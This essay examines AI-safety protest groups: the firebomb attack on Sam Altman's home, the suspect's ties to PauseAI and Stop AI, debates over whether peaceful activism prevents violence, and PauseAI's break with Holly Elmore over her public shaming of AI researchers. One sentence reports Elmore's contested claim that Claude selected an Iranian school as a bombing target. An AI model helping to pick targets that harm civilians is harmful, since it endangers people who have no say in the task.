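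He has pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that, after a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), but the defence was not seeking it for the time being. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. News outlets do not appear to have reported an outcome.

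### The suspect's links to PauseAI and Stop AI

Some online commentators called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", and wished Altman and his family safety. According to PauseAI, Moreno-Gama had joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators gave him a warning for one they considered ambiguous. PauseAI said he had no role in the organisation, joined no campaigns, attended no events and received no support. It banned him after the attack.

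PauseAI also disclosed that a moderator had started to delete his messages, which is its usual practice when it bans someone. It stopped the deletion when it realised that investigators might need the messages. It did not say how many the moderator had removed or whether anyone could restore them, which makes its account of the 34 messages harder for outsiders to check. PauseAI deserves some credit for admitting the mistake. Moderators could easily avoid repeating it by saving a copy before they delete anything.

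The press was especially struck by a message Moreno-Gama wrote on the server on 3 December 2025, twelve days after the lockdown at OpenAI: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI didn't say whether this message led to his warning. A member annoyed at the turnout for a lawful march could have written the same thing, though it looks ominous now.

Elmore told Fortune that there was "no reason to think that this person had much to do with us." She said the server was public and global, separate from the channels PauseAI US uses for organising, and that he "didn't get any further in onboarding". This is consistent with PauseAI's account. But here "us" meant only PauseAI US, whereas in November PauseAI US had spoken for PauseAI in general. The two organisations are distinct, but few people reading about the firebomb will have known that.

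Stop AI said that he joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he never posted again.

These accounts come from organisations with a strong interest in saying they barely knew him. His lawyer's account partly supports them. Newsday (2026) quoted her as saying he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" on AI, though she also has an interest in making him sound peaceful.

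### Do peaceful movements prevent violence?

PauseAI denied a connection and argued that movements like its own make attacks less likely. It said that frightened people look for ways to act, and that without organised, peaceful movements the result would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made the same argument to Fortune, saying that nonviolent organising was even more important after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

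A movement could prevent violence by keeping a frightened person busy with something useful, or by surrounding him with people who notice when he is becoming dangerous and step in. Kirchner's case casts doubt on the value of keeping busy. He had helped to found a group, organised protests and been arrested, yet he reportedly still decided that nonviolence was too slow. The case gives much better support for having other people around, because his colleagues refused him the money, called the police and warned the companies. A man with the same thoughts and no colleagues might have given no warning.

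Moreno-Gama's case is harder to interpret. PauseAI can fairly say that he was the sort of isolated person it had in mind, since he never came to an event. A sceptic can reply that he spent two years within reach of a peaceful movement and it didn't draw him in. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, we may not learn much about activism from the case. It also isn't certain that he acted alone. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout. That is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but PauseAI called him "a lone individual" before the investigation was over.

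This argument is also in some tension with PauseAI's strictness with its own members. Elmore protected PauseAI's reputation when she expelled Kirchner, and later events have made her look wise. But the expulsion meant that the people around him in 2025 were a handful of activists who shared his impatience, and nobody in PauseAI was in a position to calm him down. That doesn't justify letting members chain themselves to doors, but a movement can't expel everyone who worries it and also claim to restrain them.

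Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, suggested that peaceful protest works as an outlet only if somebody in power responds to it. He told Fortune that the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who attacked machinery, turned to violence after nobody heard their concerns. He thought that ignoring activists today could breed the same resentment, though he also thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of their groups. PauseAI seems to agree that a response is needed, because in its statement it calls on decision makers to play their part when citizens choose lawful methods. If they don't, more activists may come to the same conclusion that Kirchner reportedly did.

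PauseAI cited no research for its argument, and two cases aren't enough to settle it. The biggest difficulty is that successes are invisible, since someone who joins a letter-writing group instead of turning to violence never makes the news. Interviews with people who had considered violence and decided against it would help, particularly if they could say what changed their minds. So would case histories of attackers that recorded whether they had tried lawful activism first and why they left it.

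Comparing places with and without active groups would be less reliable. Groups form where people are already afraid, so they could look like a cause of violence even if they were preventing some of it. Sometimes the information needed for a comparison is also missing. In April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis councilman's home and left a note reading "no data centers". Until the attacker is identified, no one can say whether a peaceful group had ever reached them.

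### What rules can do on a public forum

PauseAI wrote that no organisation can predict or control everyone who joins a public server. This is true, and its rules were never designed to do so. Its volunteers sign an agreement and its protesters accept a code of conduct, but people who join a chat server promise very little and may not give their real names. Moderators can delete their posts, warn or ban them, or report threats to the police, but can't see what they do offline or ask on another group's forum.

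A ban also does little to deter someone who doesn't mind leaving. Stop AI's rule worked as intended, in that Moreno-Gama said nothing about violence on its forum. But he said nothing else there either, so nobody had a chance to find out why he had asked.

PauseAI's moderators had seen one ambiguous message, and Stop AI's had seen one odd question. Someone who knew about both might have worried more than either group did. But a shared list of worrying members would fill up with harmless people who had phrased something badly, and it would discourage frightened newcomers from talking openly. More simply, a moderator could write privately to anyone who receives such a warning, ask what they meant and check that they are all right. PauseAI has not said whether anyone did this with Moreno-Gama. It would at least have offered him the personal contact that PauseAI believes keeps people from violence.

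PauseAI could instead close the server to people it has not vetted. Elmore says PauseAI already vets volunteers to avoid association with extreme views. But a movement that needs large numbers has to let strangers look around before they commit, and vetting would not have caught a young man whose lawyer says he was advocating peaceful measures. It also would not stop outsiders from disagreeing with a group about who belongs to it. During the 2026 trial, Gazetteer SF described Reichstadter as currently affiliated with Stop AI, although Stop AI had announced in April that it had removed him the year before.

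## Can speech that accuses or alarms be at odds with nonviolence?

Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI withdrew its support from the leaders of PauseAI US because it considered their attacks on the character of people in and around AI companies contrary to nonviolence. Many people who read the announcement, including some who dislike those attacks, thought PauseAI was defining nonviolence too broadly.

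### Threats, warnings and condemnation

A threat is a statement that someone will suffer harm, usually unless they do what the speaker wants. A warning of extinction is a prediction that AI may kill everyone. Condemnation is a moral judgment of a particular person, such as calling a researcher a sellout for taking a job at Anthropic.

Of threats, warnings and condemnation, PauseAI's rules plainly forbid only threats. The movement exists to give warnings. Condemnation is harder to classify. Protesters promise to avoid verbal aggression and derogatory remarks, but a calm accusation of wrongdoing is neither, and the rules don't cover what an organiser posts from her own account. The categories can also overlap. "You will go to prison for this" is both a prediction and a condemnation, and a nervous employee might take it as a threat.

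### Can warnings of extinction radicalise people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher who blames groups like PauseAI for radicalising young people, told Fortune that apocalyptic talk about AI can do this to "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even if nobody calls for violence. Her example was *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, a 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds up a sign saying that humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI. She also named Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She said nobody should be surprised if someone takes extreme action when prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent.

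To someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone they love, a letter to their senator may seem a feeble response. A commenter in the later debate about PauseAI US wrote that if people hear that someone is about to kill them, protest is the least one should expect, and their response "really has no upper bound".

Elmore replied to Weiss-Blatt in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, a member of PauseAI US. Shapira read out a post in which Elmore had said that if Weiss-Blatt's accusations inspired someone to hurt Elmore, "my blood is on her hands." Elmore said she had received some frightening comments after the attack on Sam Altman's home. As she saw it, Weiss-Blatt had found no call to violence and was blaming PauseAI just for saying that AI is dangerous, and if that can inspire violence, so can telling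 the public that Elmore inspired an attack.

This is a fair complaint, but in making it Elmore concedes that a public accusation can endanger the person it names even if the accuser never mentions violence. That is a bigger problem for someone who publicly condemns individual AI researchers, as she does, than for someone who warns about AI in general.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Fortune that people too easily conflate groups that want to destroy technology by force with groups that want to regulate or pause it. He is right that these groups differ, but Weiss-Blatt's claim is about their listeners, and an entirely peaceful organisation could still frighten one of them into violence.

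In its essay on respectful dialogue, PauseAI acknowledges that some people feel desperate and have lost faith in democracy, and it doesn't deny that fear can end in violence. It responds by offering hope along with the warning. "We are not so-called doomers," it writes, explaining that it believes a pause is entirely achievable. It points out that the warnings don't come only from activists. Altman himself has said that getting AI wrong could mean "lights out for all of us", and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance of extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent.

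For Weiss-Blatt to be right about PauseAI in particular, its warnings would have to make some listeners more likely to attack someone than if they had heard about the danger only from people like Hinton and Altman. Little evidence supports this. The man charged with attacking Altman's home was allegedly carrying a document on extinction, which suggests that his belief in that danger influenced his choice of target. But he could have picked up the belief almost anywhere, and his lawyer says he was psychotic at the time. His message about being "close to midnight" sounds like the documentary's title, but the Doomsday Clock made that image famous decades ago.

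A great many people have heard the same warnings and hurt nobody, so the risk from any one listener must be very small. Still, a movement that hopes to reach millions of people should take even a small risk seriously. But if the warnings are true, silence could lead to far more harm than an occasional attack would. The sensible response to Weiss-Blatt is to be accurate about the danger and to tell frightened people what they can lawfully do about it, which PauseAI already tries to do.

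### Elmore's case for shaming AI company staff

Elmore spent a decade as an organiser in effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and supplied many of the first AI safety researchers. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she says she stopped commenting on its forum after the moderators reprimanded her for being upset that many of its members were "the problem". In an angrier post, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she told effective altruists that they should all be ashamed of their complicity in building a technology that could end the world. She said she would not be friends with anyone who worked for an AI lab, but that they could always contact her for help leaving.

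Elmore's best-known target is Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who announced in November 2025 that he was leaving the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. In a post explaining his decision, he wrote that companies like Anthropic are building technology that has a significant probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and Elmore responded by calling him a "sellout."

She told Shapira that Carlsmith had given every reason not to take the job and then taken it, and that she couldn't stand to see people congratulate him. In her view, hiring someone so well liked reassured Anthropic's other employees that they were doing the right thing. She also thought Carlsmith had let himself be weak, partly because he would face no punishment. A public insult is a mild punishment, and the next researcher with a job offer can see from it that he will lose some respect by joining.

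Speech that accuses can also change the minds of onlookers. Mordechai Rorvig, who interviewed Elmore for FOOM Magazine, had felt that Carlsmith deserved at least some understanding. Elmore's post made him ask whether he had been too forgiving, according to a passage she quoted in *Read "The moral critic of the AI industry"*. He found her perspective clarifying whether or not one agreed with it.

Elmore doesn't think politer criticism would work. She wrote on X that there is no "right" way to deliver it, because the people who don't want to hear it are doing wrong. But she admitted to Shapira that she says many things "with more anger than would be necessary", and some of her accusations go beyond what she can know. She said she had called Amanda Askell a bad person, partly because Askell, a philosopher who helps shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude, seemed to enjoy the public's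 image of her as the mother of a new species. Elmore also said Claude was responsible for selecting an Iranian school as a bombing target, though she conceded that "I don't think we know the answer" to exactly what happened.

### The "Berkeley trials"

Elmore goes further in *Holly's basilisk* and asks what would happen to AI company staff if a disaster finally led the world to pause AI. The title plays on Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence tortures people who didn't help build it. She thinks AI insiders worry about missing out on a superintelligent future but never about how a world that had paused AI would judge them. She answers that they might face something like the Nuremberg trials, perhaps the "Berkeley trials".

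Much of the post anticipates their defence. They could say that building superintelligence was legal, but Elmore replies that the Nazi leaders said the same of their crimes and the tribunal convicted them anyway. They could also say that somebody worse would have built it if they hadn't, which she calls the "Anthropic Defense" and compares to "just following orders". She expects this defence to sound lame to an audience of victims, particularly from companies that asked for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private. She tells them that if there is such a disaster, "you're going to be tried and you're probably going to jail."

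When Shapira questioned her, she said she opposed vigilante justice, wasn't advocating executions, and would want any tribunal to be international. She thought it would be just to jail people who knowingly put others at such risk, but she could imagine waiving jail in return for help with making AI safe. She wanted employees to imagine the outcome and leave while they still could. Shapira said he was glad she had written the post but found the idea half-baked. He would rather persuade lawmakers to ban the work and then punish anyone who continued.

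Two comments under Elmore's post show how differently readers can take this kind of language. One reader would rather "live and let live" if the companies stopped in time, but promised to be in the streets demanding an international tribunal if they caused a catastrophe first. The other compared AI to Iran as a "true evil" and wouldn't mind accidentally killing 120 children in a necessary war against it. The second reader may have been baiting Elmore, who had cited the children's deaths as a war crime.

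### PauseAI's disendorsement

PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, announced the break in an email to supporters. He wrote that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership", meaning Elmore and her fellow leaders, but looked forward to working with supporters in the United States.

PauseAI said it endorses pointing out harmful actions but condemns attacks on people's character, which are "not aligned with our fundamental commitment to nonviolence". It also had practical objections, as it didn't believe that it could win by vilifying people it wanted to bring to the table, or build a lasting movement on "personal drama and shaming". In the essay on respectful dialogue, PauseAI is more emphatic about the principle, saying it avoids personal attacks because it believes they are unethical, not because they would fail.

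Someone who replied to *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* tried to draw a similar line with examples. In their view, it is fine to tell an AI developer "The work you're doing is evil", but not that he is evil. They would also accept telling him that if he ignores the experts he is "being a disgusting creep", but not "You're a creep". Few people addressed this way would notice the difference, and the permitted wording would still breach PauseAI's rule on respect at protests.

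Several commenters thought the distinction was absurd. We learn about people's character mainly from their actions, and we need to judge it to decide whom to trust. If an executive has repeatedly broken safety commitments, a government negotiating with his company should know that he tends to break his word. One critic called the ability to judge character a foundation of ethical cooperation and thought that treating such judgments as violence was a serious mistake.

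PauseAI's idea does have a respectable history, however. Martin Luther King Jr. taught that nonviolent resistance should be directed against evil rather than the people doing it, and that it should avoid hatred as well as physical force. Yet in his most famous speech he denounced Alabama's "vicious racists" and mocked its governor. King's example supports PauseAI's view that nonviolence can mean more than avoiding physical force, but it doesn't support a blanket ban on harsh words about people.

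One commenter suggested, more practically, that organisations should stick to observations and leave judgments of character to individuals. PauseAI can check whether Anthropic dropped a commitment, but it can't know an executive's motives, and its members will disagree about them. The suggestion is harder to apply to Elmore because, according to another commenter, she says that her personal attacks do represent the views of PauseAI US.

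### Is calling for a trial a call for violence?

One commenter argued that Elmore's proposal for trials went beyond criticism and amounted to a call for indirect violence by the state. Another found this baffling. He wrote that courts exist so that people don't have to settle such things by force, and that a commitment to nonviolence that rules out putting someone on trial is "just extremely silly".

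The second commenter is right about trials in general, because all laws ultimately depend on force. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* acknowledges this with a quotation about armed men collecting taxes, but argues that two forms of violence still differ in an important way. PauseAI could hardly deny that laws depend on force, since it wants governments to halt frontier AI, and a halt means little unless they can punish companies that ignore it.

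Nuremberg is a more troubling model than an ordinary court. The main tribunal sentenced 12 men to death, and its critics have always objected that it punished some acts that weren't crimes when the defendants committed them. It hanged the propagandist Julius Streicher, so one commenter worried that people who had merely argued for AI might face trial too. The commenter who defended trials said he meant prosecution under existing law, for offences such as reckless endangerment, and had no interest in retroactive laws. But Elmore told Shapira that the trials she proposed would require "a new kind of crime against humanity", so his defence, though sound, doesn't apply to her proposal.

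### Was the real motive money or reputation?

Some readers suspected that PauseAI had cut ties to please its funders. One commenter said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a major funder of AI safety work, had refused to support PauseAI because SFF wouldn't fund advocacy or anything resembling "calls for violence". He said SFF defined the phrase so broadly that it included jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence, and that the refusal had made PauseAI paranoid about offending people. He cited no document for this account of a private decision.

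Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups have been very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. PauseAI and PauseAI US also face problems from sharing a name. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* told PauseAI that it was wrong to think a note saying the two were distinct could separate their reputations. Others suggested that Elmore should give up the PauseAI name, or that PauseAI should choose a new one.

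None of this shows that PauseAI's stated reasons were insincere. The announcement appealed to results as well as principle, and an organisation can sincerely object to a partner's conduct while also worrying that the association harms it. One sympathetic commenter guessed that PauseAI really objected to Elmore's whole manner, and cited a general rule because a detailed list of complaints would have looked petty. That would explain why the rule is broader than it needs to be. Another commenter thought PauseAI had legitimate reasons for the break and said that in its position he would be frantic to cut ties, but he didn't endorse all of its reasoning.

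### What condemnation can cost

Elmore's critics have a better case about consequences. One commenter drew on the strategists Sun Tzu and Thomas Schelling to argue that you should leave your opponents a way to retreat. An engineer who expects to go to prison if the pause campaign succeeds has a strong reason to make sure it fails. The commenter would exempt almost all AI development before 4 September 2026 from punishment and enforce any new laws firmly after that. Elmore does give individuals a way out by offering to help them quit, but a researcher who spent five years at Anthropic might wonder whether leaving now would be enough to protect him from punishment.

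Condemnation can also drive away allies. A supporter in Britain said Elmore's hostility had made them uneasy about joining PauseAI UK, because they assumed the wider movement endorsed it. Someone else had disliked PauseAI for about a year because of the American group. A person who works on AI safety was tired of hearing people compared to slaveholders for attending a conference. The movement needs some of these people. Replying to a researcher under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, one campaigner said their meetings with politicians couldn't work without technical research to point to. Some of the people who do that research work for the companies Elmore tells them to leave.

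These are anecdotes, and others point the other way. Shapira wrote that her willingness to go further makes it easier for him to criticise people in public, which is a version of the radical flank effect. According to one commenter, she also believes her call-outs bring in donations and recruits. Nobody in the debate offered figures for how many people her posts attract or put off.

PauseAI's suggestion that condemnation leads to violence is the hardest to assess. A frightened person could plausibly find it easier to hurt someone after hearing that he is evil than after hearing that his company should stop. But PauseAI offered no example of this happening, and Elmore's posts direct people's anger towards resignations and court cases. The danger is greatest when an accusation is false or names someone with little power over what the company does, because the accused can't resolve the grievance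 even by agreeing to the accuser's demands.
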